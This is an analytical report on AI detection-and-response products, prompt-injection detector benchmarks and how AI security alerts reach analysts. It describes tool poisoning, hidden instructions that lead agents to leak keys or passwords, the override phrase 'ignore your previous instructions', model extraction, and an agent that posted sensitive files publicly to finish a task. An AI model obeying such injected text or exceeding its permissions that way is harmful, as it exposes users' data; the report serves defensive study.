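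A larger problem is that Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises. Suppose distillers extract 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, and Anthropic recognises 80 billion of them. After the new measures, it recognises 4 billion, a fall of 95%. If the unrecognised part has grown from 20 billion to 40 billion because the remaining copiers are better disguised, the total has fallen by only 56%, to 44 billion.

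The restrictions on reasoning probably reduced some undetected copying too, because they don't depend on recognising the copier, so the real drop in copying may well be large. But some of the copying may have moved elsewhere. When Zhipu gave up on Fable, it turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic warns that one company's defences may achieve little if attackers can switch to a less protected model.

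Anthropic could estimate how many copying campaigns it misses by hiring outside testers to run disguised ones without telling the staff who look for them. If the staff found 12 of 20, the detection rate would be about 60% for campaigns of that kind. The testers would need to include relayed requests from real customers, since these are the hardest to distinguish from ordinary use.

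## CrowdStrike's AIDR and the shift from models to prompts and agents

Many more companies use another company's language model than own one that a competitor would want to copy. The users' security teams worry about what employees paste into a chatbot or what an agent might do after reading a malicious web page. CrowdStrike, best known for endpoint detection and response, sells its AIDR product to these companies.

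### From Pangea to Falcon Guardian

CrowdStrike entered the market by acquiring Pangea, a start-up whose software checked the prompts and answers of AI applications for attacks and leaked data. When it announced the deal in September 2025, it promised the industry's "first complete" AIDR (CrowdStrike, 2025), although HiddenLayer had renamed its own product AI Detection & Response in March 2024. "Pangea brought us AIDR," CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, says in an interview reported by Villamil (2026) in *AI detection and response emerges as a security category*. He adds that CrowdStrike thought of AIDR as a category more than a product.

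The technology went on sale as Falcon AIDR in December. CrowdStrike (2025) said the product drew on research into more than 180 prompt injection techniques. Pangea's separate service is disappearing, and NVIDIA's *Pangea AI Guard integration*, a help page for developers, directs users to CrowdStrike's product. In March, CrowdStrike (2026) announced tools for finding agents on employees' computers and detecting threats there.

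CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (July 2026) defines the category as detecting, investigating and responding to threats "targeting and originating from AI systems" while those systems run. Including threats that originate from AI systems is a change from MLDR, which treated the model as the victim. CrowdStrike's threat hunters once saw an agent try to finish a data-sharing task by putting sensitive company files on a public file-sharing site. The company doesn't mention an attacker in this case, and a detector that looks only for attacks on the model might have missed it.

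The definition also requires one platform that covers endpoints, cloud systems and online business software and can stop an action as it happens. This suits CrowdStrike, which sells such a platform. It would exclude a specialist firm that monitors a single application.

On 1 September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, which includes Falcon AIDR and adds more control over agents on endpoints. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) calls enforcement the main addition because Guardian can shut down agents the security team hasn't approved.

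It is less clear how much of Guardian customers could use at first. Villamil reports that CrowdStrike made it generally available at the launch, but NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, an analyst's note, says the company gave no availability date for the endpoint features. CrowdStrike's press release mentions Windows and macOS. A CrowdStrike (2026) blog post from the same day adds Linux, but in late November the product page still listed discovery of agents on Linux as "coming soon".

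### What the product inspects

Falcon AIDR gets its data from collectors, small pieces of software that copy or intercept AI traffic. CrowdStrike (2025) lists collectors for browsers, applications, agents, cloud services and gateways, which are servers that a company's requests to AI models pass through.

Suppose an employee pastes a customer's complaint containing a credit card number into a chatbot. The browser collector sends the text to AIDR, where a detector recognises the number. The company's policy determines whether AIDR only records the event, replaces the digits with asterisks, or blocks the message.

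CrowdStrike's *Prompt Rules*, part of the AIDR documentation, describes a dozen detectors. Some detect prompt injection, passwords, personal data or links to known malicious sites. Others relate more to company policy than to security, such as one that detects competitors' names.

Two of the detectors examine the tools and skills an agent can use. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each tool comes with a written description. The model reads the description to decide when to use the tool, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. For example, a weather tool's description might tell the agent to send its system prompt along with every request. CrowdStrike checks for this "tool poisoning", and for tools that copy another tool's name or description. The other detector examines skills, which are packages of instructions and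 code that teach an agent a new task. CrowdStrike says attackers used skills in early 2026 to steal data from users of the agent OpenClaw.

Guardian adds records of activity on the computer itself. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise a project, and a hidden instruction in the project makes the agent upload a private key. Even if a prompt detector misses the instruction, the agent still has to open the key file and start a program that connects to an outside address, and CrowdStrike's endpoint software can record both. Guardian links these actions to the prompt and tool calls that came before them, so an analyst can see that the developer only asked for a summary.

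However, agents often have good reasons for doing unusual things. In July, CrowdStrike reported that agents were setting off detection leads at 2.5 times the rate of humans on the endpoints it monitors. Leads are only starting points for an investigation, and the figure doesn't show how many turned out to be real threats. It could mean that agents are dangerous, or that rules written for human behaviour raise many false alarms on them.

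### Where it can stop something

The July definition includes blocking, redacting, isolating and revoking as responses. Falcon AIDR's prompt rules cover the first two in some detail. They can mask or encrypt text, or "defang" a malicious address by changing it so that nobody can click on it by accident.

Whether AIDR can block a request depends on where the rule runs. On endpoints, only rules for text entered in a browser can block requests. According to *Prompt Rules*, all other endpoint rules work in "Report Only Mode", where AIDR logs the event and lets the request continue. Collectors that read logs can't block requests because they receive the data afterwards. An application that calls AIDR directly gets back a field marking the request as blocked, but its developer has to write the code that stops the request.

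In July, CrowdStrike wrote that detection without interception is "observation, not protection". By that standard, many of the endpoint rules only observe. Parts of Guardian may do more, because CrowdStrike's product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, describes hooks that enforce policy inside Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. A buyer should still ask for a list of the rules that block actions and the agents each rule covers.

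Connections to other companies' products can also weaken the controls. TrueFoundry says its AI gateway sends AIDR the text of a tool call without the tool's name in the expected field. Rules that block a specific tool therefore don't work there, although rules about the text do.

CrowdStrike has taken longer to offer a way to isolate an agent. In early September, its chief product officer, AJ Shipley, told SiliconANGLE that the company didn't have a kill switch for rogue agents. Two months later, it announced one. Administrators can use the switch to shut down an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026).

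The product page describes a narrower switch, which cuts off access to chosen AI models and providers at the gateway. A version that targets particular types of agent is still to come. If a company has 500 agents that use the same model, cutting off the model would stop all of them. It wouldn't stop an upload that an agent had already started, or an agent whose requests don't go through the gateway.

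Revoking means taking away an agent's permissions. Shipley described a related product that gives each agent its own identity and grants it access only for the length of a task. This limits the damage even if every detector fails, because an agent with no access to the payroll system can't leak salaries from it.

### Coverage of poisoning, evasion and extraction

CrowdStrike says AIDR must protect seven layers, including "data" and "models". But the list of detectors in *Prompt Rules* doesn't suggest that this protection covers the attacks MLDR was built for, as a comparison with HiddenLayer's published claims shows.

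| Attack or risk | CrowdStrike | HiddenLayer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Documented detector | Claimed |
| Leaks of personal data | Documented detector | Claimed |
| Malicious tool descriptions | Documented detector | No specific claim |
| Harmful actions by agents | Claimed for Guardian | Claimed |
| Evasion of a classifier | No detector listed | Claimed, with one demonstration |
| Model extraction | No detector listed | Claimed |
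| Data poisoning | No detector listed | Claimed for models that learn from users' inputs |

Despite its name, tool poisoning changes the text an agent reads and doesn't involve training data. CrowdStrike's "Emoji" detector looks for invisible characters and for words that mix alphabets, which attackers use to get past text filters. It wouldn't detect an altered photo or a malware file with extra text attached. CrowdStrike's researchers have also published a method for finding backdoored LoRA adapters, but *Prompt Rules* doesn't include it.

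These gaps matter little to customers who rent their models, but more to a bank with its own fraud model. Falcon AIDR might record useful evidence if the bank sent its traffic through a collector, but someone would still have to build a detector for evasion or extraction.

### How a prompt injection detector decides

Searching for known patterns takes the least computation. A rule might flag any text that contains "ignore your previous instructions". Rules like this are fast and easy to understand, but an attacker can evade them by rewording or translating the sentence.

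A trained classifier can recognise attacks that nobody has written a rule for. Its developer takes a small language model and trains it on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. For each new text, the classifier calculates one number for "attack", a, and one for "harmless", h, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(h − a))

If a is 3 and h is 1, the score is 0.88. Most such classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once, so F5's *Prompt Guard*, for instance, splits long documents into overlapping chunks and scores each one. Without the overlap, an attack could be split between two chunks and look harmless in both.

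A language-model judge is a general model that receives a question about the text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two judges the user's request and a tool's output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score compares the probabilities of the first word of the answer:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Knowing the user's request helps in principle, because "Forward this to the accounts team" is suspicious if the user asked for a summary but normal if the user asked the agent to deal with the email. Like other detectors built on language models, the judge is vulnerable to prompt injection.

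With either method, the detector raises an alert when the score passes a threshold, which F5 sets to 0.5 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and causes more false alarms. But if a harmless message scores higher than an attack, say 0.90 against 0.85, any threshold that catches the attack also flags the message.

Pangea's *Prompt Guard Settings* describes a combination of hand-written rules, trained classifiers, small models trained for the task, large models in the cloud, and separate checks that recognise harmless prompts. Customers can also add their own examples of harmless and malicious prompts. If a new prompt is similar enough to a harmless example, the service labels it "benign". This is a sensible way to fix repeated false alarms, but a loose similarity setting could let through an attack that closely resembles a harmless example. CrowdStrike's version still accepts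 both kinds of example.

### What happens on an agent's real inputs

In September 2025, CrowdStrike advertised Pangea's technology as having "up to 99% efficacy" against prompt injection. The figure comes from internal testing, and the announcement doesn't specify the dataset or false alarm rate.

Other developers report similar numbers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper about a rival detector, mentions a classifier with 98.49% accuracy and a 0.5% false alarm rate on 465 test records. With so few records, that rate means at most two false alarms. The paper also notes that such classifiers do well partly because their training and test data come from the same source.

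Liu's study is a harder test. It covers 15 downloadable detectors and the two judges, but not CrowdStrike's product. Liu tested them on the kind of data an agent reads, such as calendar entries and payment records, taken from two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

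Both benchmarks include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and saved the outputs, 339 from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. These were certain to be harmless because the data contained no attacks yet. Liu then planted attacks in the data, for example in a calendar event or a product name, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that changed as an attack. This was more reliable than searching for the attack's text, because AgentDojo can break up lines when it formats an output.

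Liu also used BIPIA, a benchmark with attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers to coding questions. To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless items in each test. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | AgentDojo: false alarms at the default threshold | AgentDojo: tasks with a false alarm | AgentDojo: attacks detected | τ-bench: attacks detected | BIPIA: attacks detected |
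| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
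| Llama 3.1 as a judge | Not reported | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A 2025 comparison of nine free detectors, which Liu cites, used part of BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard was effective against injections hidden in documents. PIGuard is effective on BIPIA, but a company that relied on this comparison to protect an agent like AgentDojo's would have caught only about one attack in 50. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged the harmless message "Password updated." with a score of 1.00.

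ProtectAI v2 did badly everywhere, which matters because people use it in practice. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, a toolkit for protecting finished applications, with this classifier inside. Testing on ordinary documents would not have revealed the problem, because ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. It flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

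Training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Their training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks that used those 53 texts and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs' developers trained their detector on data that looks like an agent's inputs. Liu found no overlap between that data and the benchmarks, although the search could only find exact copies.

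False alarm rates carried over from one agent benchmark to the other much better than detection rates did. Liu measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for detection. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ for detection was 0.01. A company can therefore learn quite a lot about false alarms by running a detector on its own harmless traffic for a week. To estimate the detection rate, it would have to plant attacks in its own tools' data, as Liu did.

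Even the best detector could cause trouble for agents on long tasks. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but that result is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. It flagged 0.7% on τ-bench, where each task needs only two or three tool calls. If a coding agent reads 100 tool outputs during a task and false alarms occur at random at the τ-bench rate, the chance of at least one is about 50%. Stopping the task at every flag would make the agent nearly useless, so the company would probably drop the flagged output or ask a person.

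The detection rates are also too optimistic. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless data used in the test, and the attacks came from public collections and weren't designed to target any of these detectors. Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers can get past most published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks by adapting to each defence.

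Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared a wider range of products, 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells such detectors. They note that an earlier comparison came from a vendor whose products topped most of its categories.

The two best specialised detectors beat general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at detecting prompt injection. This fits Liu's finding that judges did worse than the best specialised detectors, although Liu used much smaller models as judges. For jailbreaks, where a user tries to get a model to break its own rules, general models had higher median detection rates on three of four datasets and a lower median false alarm rate. But the closed frontier models among them cost 10 to 100 times as much.

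### Delay

A detector that blocks has to finish its check before the agent can continue. In its 2025 announcement, CrowdStrike promised a delay of under 30 milliseconds, measured on graphics processors close to the application. By September 2026, the claimed delay was under 100 milliseconds, according to NAND Research. The two figures may come from different setups, so the product hasn't necessarily become slower.

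The setup alone can make a large difference to a detector's delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports median delays of 14.3 and 32.75 milliseconds for the same detector, depending on how the developers ran it. A difference between two vendors' figures could easily come from their hardware rather than their detectors.

Some requests also take much longer than the median. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a detector that analyzes some texts a second time, more thoroughly. Its developers report a median delay of 53 milliseconds and an average of 104, but 5% of requests take 571 milliseconds or more. Half a second hardly matters to a person typing to a chatbot. If an agent waits for the detector after each of 100 tool calls, the average delay would add about 10 seconds to the task, which is still tolerable for most work.

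### The case for several layers

Vendors combine detectors to compensate for the weaknesses of each one. *Gate AI* says its combination has none of the blind spots of its parts. CrowdStrike argues more broadly for watching agents from inside the agent, in the computer's network traffic and in the operating system.

Two layered detectors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 4% if they fail independently. If both miss the same attacks, they still miss 20%. Their false alarms also add up, so two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless text could together flag nearly 2%.

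Two text classifiers with similar training data will probably miss many of the same attacks. Liu found that every approach missed whole classes of attack outside its training data. Combining PIGuard with Horizon-Labs should cover more kinds of input, but at its default threshold PIGuard would falsely flag almost a third of AgentDojo's harmless outputs.

CrowdStrike's argument is stronger because its layers monitor different things. Clever wording can fool a classifier, but it doesn't hide that an agent opened a private key and connected to an unknown server. Some harmful actions still look normal, such as when an attacker persuades an agent to pay a false invoice with its usual payment tool. CrowdStrike also hasn't published a test showing how many attacks the layers together catch that the prompt detector misses.

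In November, CrowdStrike announced another layer, which learns how each agent and its user normally behave and reports unusual behaviour. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Shipley as saying it is for agents that act abnormally without breaking a rule. It could catch the false invoice if the recipient or amount were unusual. It could also raise many false alarms whenever a company gives its agents a new model, since their behaviour might change suddenly.

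### Acquisitions and the future of separate products

CrowdStrike has kept buying specialist companies. In November, it agreed to buy Fiddler AI for about $400 million and Dreadnode for about $95 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Alspach cites. Fiddler's software tests agents, records their decisions and filters harmful prompts. Dreadnode attacks AI systems with more than 100 techniques to find weaknesses. Its tests could help CrowdStrike improve Guardian, but once CrowdStrike owns Dreadnode, good results from those tests won't be independent evidence that Guardian works.

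Other security companies are doing the same. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, points to Cisco's purchase of Astrix, 1Password's purchase of Apono and Check Point's move to buy Cyata, all in 2026 and all aimed at controlling the identities of agents and other software. In an interview, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Care compares the market to the early days of fraud detection, when vendors sold separate tools for recognising devices or applying rules. Buyers later wanted one system that combined the signals and decided on each transaction.

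Care expects scanners for model files, inventories of AI components and most tools for checking AI settings to become features of larger platforms. Care also expects gateways and the model providers' own safeguards to absorb separate prompt injection detectors. Care thinks the products that survive will decide, while an agent is running, what it may do and on whose behalf.

This is one analyst's opinion, but it fits Pangea's history. Pangea's detector went from a separate service to one part of Guardian in about a year. A combined product is easier for buyers to manage but may be harder to judge. Liu could test 15 detectors because their developers let people download them, but outsiders have a harder time separately testing a detector that is built into a large platform.

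## How AI security alerts reach a security operations centre

An AI security alert is much easier to triage if it comes with the evidence. The published documentation from CrowdStrike, Splunk and Microsoft is enough to trace an alert most of the way from the model to a SOC analyst.

### A CrowdStrike event

When CrowdStrike's AIDR checks a prompt or an answer, it writes an event to the company's SIEM. CrowdStrike's help page *Next-Gen SIEM* gives a full, fictional example of such an event, in which a contractor uses a human resources chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 79 milliseconds, AIDR finds two names and an email address in the latest message and replaces them with labels such as "PERSON".

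The event records the user, the IP address, the application, the model, the policy that applied, and the message before and after any change. Its status is "blocked" if AIDR stopped the request, "transformed" if AIDR changed the text, and "alerted" if a rule in report-only mode would have blocked the request.

The event's one-line summary records only that AIDR detected and redacted personal data. An analyst would have to read the conversation to notice the most suspicious part. In an earlier message, the person using Nedry's account claimed to be John Hammond, gave a Social Security number and asked about changing a health insurance plan.

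The event also includes the description of a tool the chatbot can use. The description contains an instruction, headed "IMPORTANT", for the model to brace itself before using the tool. This looks like a harmless imitation of tool poisoning, but AIDR didn't flag it because the example policy used only the personal data detector.

### Splunk's hourly rule

Splunk, a Cisco company, publishes a detection rule for alerts from Cisco AI Defense, which inspects the prompts and answers of AI applications. According to Splunk's *Cisco AI Defense Security Alerts by Application Name*, the rule is off by default. Once a customer turns it on, it runs every hour and covers events between 10 and 70 minutes old, so an event from 10:51 misses the 11:00 run and waits until noon.

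The rule groups each application's events into ten-minute windows and rates their severity. It rates a prompt injection "high" if AI Defense allowed it and "medium" if AI Defense blocked it, which makes sense because a blocked injection probably did no harm.

The rule adds to a risk score, and Splunk opens a case for an analyst only when the score is high enough. Splunk describes the aim as one high-confidence finding "instead of a queue of noise". The rule adds 50 points, so if a company opens cases at 100 points, two results open a case. Like counting flagged queries per account, this should improve precision if the signals that add up come from the same attacker.

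The rule adds points to an application, not to a user, so if 10,000 customers share a chatbot, two unrelated prompts could open a case. An attacker who tried one prompt on each of five applications would leave each of them at 50 points. The rule's search also calculates a score from 20 to 100 based on severity, but the published settings appear to add 50 points regardless of severity.

Splunk leaves some of the most serious events to related rules. This rule skips high-risk events when an application and connection produce at least five different ones within ten minutes. It also skips events in which AI Defense let personal data through. A company that turned on only this rule could therefore get a result for a single attempted injection but miss a burst of 20 attempts.

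The result lists the application, the model, the policies involved and the event numbers. It doesn't include the prompt or the user's name, so the analyst has to look up the events in another system.

### Microsoft's alerts, sorted by attack

Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's security product for cloud services, can monitor AI models and applications that run on Azure. A version of Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* from before a change in July 2026 lists 17 alerts for applications and 12 for agents. They fall into these groups:

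| Type of attack | Application alerts | Agent alerts | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 3 | 3 | Medium, or high for invisible text |
| Probing for instructions or abilities | 1 | 2 | Low |
| Phishing links | 3 | 3 | High |
| Leaked credentials or sensitive data | 2 | 0 | Medium |
| Suspicious access or use of permissions | 5 | 3 | Medium or high |
| Running up the customer's bill | 2 | 1 | Medium |
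| Unusual use of a tool | 1 | 0 | Low |
| Poisoned training data, evasion of a classifier or model extraction | 0 | 0 | None |

Microsoft says that Defender for AI provides alerts for data poisoning. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a guide on Microsoft's community site, labels two of 15 alerts as poisoning. One goes off when an application sends a user a known phishing link, and the other when a user sends one to the application. Neither alert checks the training data. Poisoned training data could cause the first, but so could a malicious web page that the model has just read.

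The guide also describes model extraction as one of five main threats to generative AI, but none of the 15 alerts has that label. The closest is probably the "wallet attack" alert for unusually high volume, which Microsoft designed to catch people running up a customer's bill.

Microsoft rates access through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, as "high" severity, and an application's unexpected use of a tool as "low". A harmless user who cares about privacy could trigger a higher-rated alert than an agent under an attacker's control. Microsoft may have rated the tool alert low because unusual tool use is often innocent, but an analyst who handles the most severe alerts first would reach it last.

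Microsoft's Defender XDR can group related alerts into a single incident. In Microsoft's example, an attacker takes over an agent's identity, which sets off one alert from the model's logs, another from Defender for Cloud and a third about an unusual access token. If an organisation hasn't connected its systems, the analyst sees separate incidents in two consoles and may not realise they are related.

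Microsoft added agent alerts to its Defender plan for AI services on 2 February 2026, then moved them to a separate product, Agent 365, on 1 July. Miller (2026), in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365*, says the move increased costs. Customers who already used Agent 365 to block risky actions had to set up their blocking rules again, or the blocking stopped. Alerts from the old rules became searchable records, so a SOC that relied on them had to build new alerts.

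### What an analyst needs

To judge an alert, an analyst needs to know what the user or attacker typed, who sent it, which model received it, what the model did next and whether any of this is unusual. The three systems supply different parts of this information.

| Evidence | CrowdStrike event | Splunk rule for Cisco | Microsoft alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Yes, in the full event | No | Suspicious excerpts, if the customer turns them on |
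| User | Yes, if the application supplies it | No | If the application supplies it |
| Model | Name | Name | Name of the deployment |
| Tools | Descriptions of available tools | No | An alert for unusual use |
| Past behaviour | Analyst searches earlier events | Risk score for the application | Some alerts compare with past use |

The model's version is easy to overlook. CrowdStrike's example event records "gpt-4o", which doesn't identify the exact release. If the developer switches to a newer release after an attack, an analyst who repeats the attack may find that it no longer works and wrongly close the case. The event does include the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which helps the analyst if the developer changed the prompt instead.

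The audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, records who used the assistant, when, and which files it accessed, but not the prompt or the answer. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a playbook for investigating Copilot and Azure AI incidents from this kind of record. TechInformed reports that investigators who need the prompts or answers have to get them from separate tools for legal searches or data security.

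The playbook also warns against reading too much into single signals. A field called "JailbreakDetected" marks only a possible jailbreak. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour is worth checking, but a keen user or an automated task could produce as many. Some agents don't require a login, so the analyst may have no name to investigate.

Sometimes changes to an AI agent aren't logged at all. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log four kinds of change to an agent's settings. An attacker with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, turned off the recording of conversations and then questioned the agent anonymously. Microsoft fixed the logging by October. But Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that two of the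 four kinds of change were logged only intermittently in March 2026, although Microsoft's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

Companies that run models on their own machines may get even less information from their logs. Splunk tested Ollama, a popular program for running models this way, and found that its logs were unstructured text that usually left out the prompts. Splunk's researcher had to install a particular version of Ollama and write conversion scripts before the logs were usable.

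### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Prompts can contain passwords, medical questions or complaints about a manager. Storing them in a SIEM makes investigation easier, but it also lets more people read them and gives an intruder one place to find them all.

In CrowdStrike's example, AIDR removes two names and an email address from the message, but the event keeps the original values in its list of findings. The event also includes a Social Security number from an earlier message, because AIDR checked only the latest one. If an employee pastes a password into a chatbot, AIDR might redact it before it reaches the chatbot but still copy it into the SIEM.

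To limit this, CrowdStrike offers a second view of the events without the prompts, answers, internet addresses or detected values. This view doesn't remove the user's name, so an analyst can still see whose prompt set off a detector. However, the analyst can't tell whether the detector was right and wouldn't notice a contractor claiming to be John Hammond.

Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* describes an optional setting that adds only the suspicious parts of prompts and answers to Azure alerts. This seems a good compromise for triage, since analysts can see the suspicious text while most of the conversation stays out of the SOC. It is less useful for model extraction, where each excerpt may look harmless on its own.

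Microsoft deliberately left the text of prompts out of the Copilot audit log for privacy and security, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. But Office 365 IT Pros' *The Open Nature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Diagnostic Logs* (2026) found that a diagnostic log, which can contain up to 30 of a user's interactions from the past 30 days, shows the prompts in plain text to the administrator who creates it. A company that promises its staff private prompts would need to check logs like these as well as the audit log.

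### How vendors apply ATLAS labels

HiddenLayer's alerts carried MITRE ATLAS identifiers in 2022, and other vendors now use them too. Expel, which runs SOC services for its customers, gives each detection one main ATLAS technique, according to Crone's *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* (2026). It bases the label on observed behaviour, not on the intent an analyst suspects.

In Crone's example, an employee uploads a PDF from a supplier to Anthropic's Claude. The file contains instructions in tiny white text for Claude to search the company's systems for passwords and summarise what it finds. Expel's detection flags instructions that the user never typed, followed by a search unrelated to the user's request. Expel labels the instructions as prompt injection and the search as tool misuse. Crone says that an analyst who has never seen this attack can, within a minute, look up the techniques,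 read about related ones and know what to check next.

Expel says it covers 13 of the 16 ATLAS tactics, but a tactic can include many techniques, and one detection could be enough to count it as covered. The three missing tactics are reconnaissance, resource development and the preparation of an attack. Crone argues that no SOC can detect these because they happen on the attacker's own machines. Most of Skylight's work on Cylance also happened on Skylight's own machines.

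Microsoft, however, uses the label "Reconnaissance" for alerts about people who question a chatbot to learn its hidden instructions, and the chatbot's owner can record those questions. Two vendors can therefore report different coverage because they use the same label differently.

CrowdStrike's sample dashboard shows what happens without Expel's second rule. It labels a blocked message "LLM Prompt Injection" if the language detector flagged it, so at a company that allows only English, it could count a harmless question in Finnish as an attack. It labels a blocked mention of a competitor "Financial Harm". If a blocked prompt contains both an injection and a password, the dashboard counts only "Unsecured Credentials". One chart labels only blocked requests, so it leaves out injections that a report-only rule detected.

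A rule with an ATLAS identifier can still be weak. Splunk's test rule for Ollama has the identifier for prompt injection, but it goes off if a log message contains a word such as "ignore" or "system", or any square or curly brackets, which appear in almost any piece of code. Splunk built the rule as a laboratory demonstration, and a SOC that copied it unchanged would probably get many false alarms.

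### Shared log formats

A company that uses several monitoring products would like one rule to work on the events from all of them. CrowdStrike's example uses a shared format, the Elastic Common Schema, for basic details such as the user and the internet address, but puts the prompt, the model and the detectors' results in CrowdStrike's own fields. CrowdStrike writes "blocked" in a field called "status", while Cisco writes "block" in one called "event_action", so even counting blocked prompts across both products requires translating between the two formats.

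Two wider standards cover part of the gap. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, has conventions for calls to generative models. They cover the model's name, the number of tokens and the tools the model called, but recording the prompt and answer is optional, so an application could follow the conventions fully and still leave an analyst without the text. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format for security events, and a product can send an AI alert as one of its general detection events. This makes alerts easier to collect and compare, but it can't add details the application never recorded, such as a user's name.

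### Triage of a suspected extraction

Suppose an insurer sells access to a model that reads descriptions of damaged cars and estimates the repair cost. One customer, a chain of garages, normally sends 2,000 descriptions a day. One day it sends 40,000 in six hours, and Defender raises its volume alert with medium severity. The alert's description covers a possible attempt to run up the insurer's bill, but not a possible attempt to copy the model.

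The analyst first checks whether the requests come from the garages. A new internet address or unfamiliar software would suggest a stolen access key. So would an earlier alert about leaked credentials, especially if somebody then listed the account's keys. Microsoft's playbook looks for these two events within an hour of each other. If the key seems stolen, the analyst should replace it at once, even though this interrupts the customer's service.

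If the access looks normal, the garages may be processing old records, a program may be stuck in a loop, or somebody may be copying the model. The analyst can't tell which from the volume, but can limit the account within minutes to 300 requests an hour, down from about 6,700. That still allows the customer's usual 2,000 requests over a working day. anas_hadidi recommends rate limits and usage caps for this alert. The analyst should also save the logs before the system deletes them.

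If the alert had to pass through a rule that runs on the same schedule as Splunk's, it could arrive up to 70 minutes late, and the customer would have received another 7,800 answers by then.

The insurer should decide in advance who may take each action. An analyst could have permission to set a temporary limit, since the insurer can easily undo it. Suspending a paying customer is a bigger step, so the manager responsible for the service should make that decision, with advice from a lawyer if the contract forbids copying. Somebody who knows the customer can also call to ask for an explanation, which may settle the matter quickly but would warn a customer who is dishonest.

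The data science team has to judge whether the requests would be useful for copying the model. Real damage reports involve popular cars far more often than rare ones, while a copier might cover every make evenly or change one detail at a time. The team could also train a small model on the 40,000 descriptions and answers, then compare its estimates with the original's on new cases. If they nearly match, the customer may already have enough data for a good copy, in which case the rate limit came too late. This work could take days, and the team can't do it if the insurer kept only metadata.

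Because the alert is about costs, the analyst may close the case before it gets that far if the customer confirms the traffic and agrees to pay. A customer who is copying the model would willingly do both.

### How many organisations are ready

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews at 28 organisations. Interviewees at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before most companies used language models, so the findings are best treated as historical.

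The recent surveys come from companies that sell security products. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports on a survey by SandboxAQ, which sells such protection. In the same survey, 85% of organisations planned to spend more on AI security within two years. "AI protection" could mean many things, so the headline's 6% of chief information security officers (CISOs) isn't a reliable estimate of how many had a monitor like MLDR.

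According to NHI Mgmt Group's *Agentic AI breach risk is rising fast, but are controls keeping up?*, 31% of respondents to HiddenLayer's 2026 survey didn't know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. Missing logs could explain this, though some respondents may not be the people who would hear about a breach. HiddenLayer (2026) gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders, but HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) refers to more than 500 professionals. The company also calls AI-specific incident response "uneven". It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the description is consistent with the logging gaps that Datadog found.

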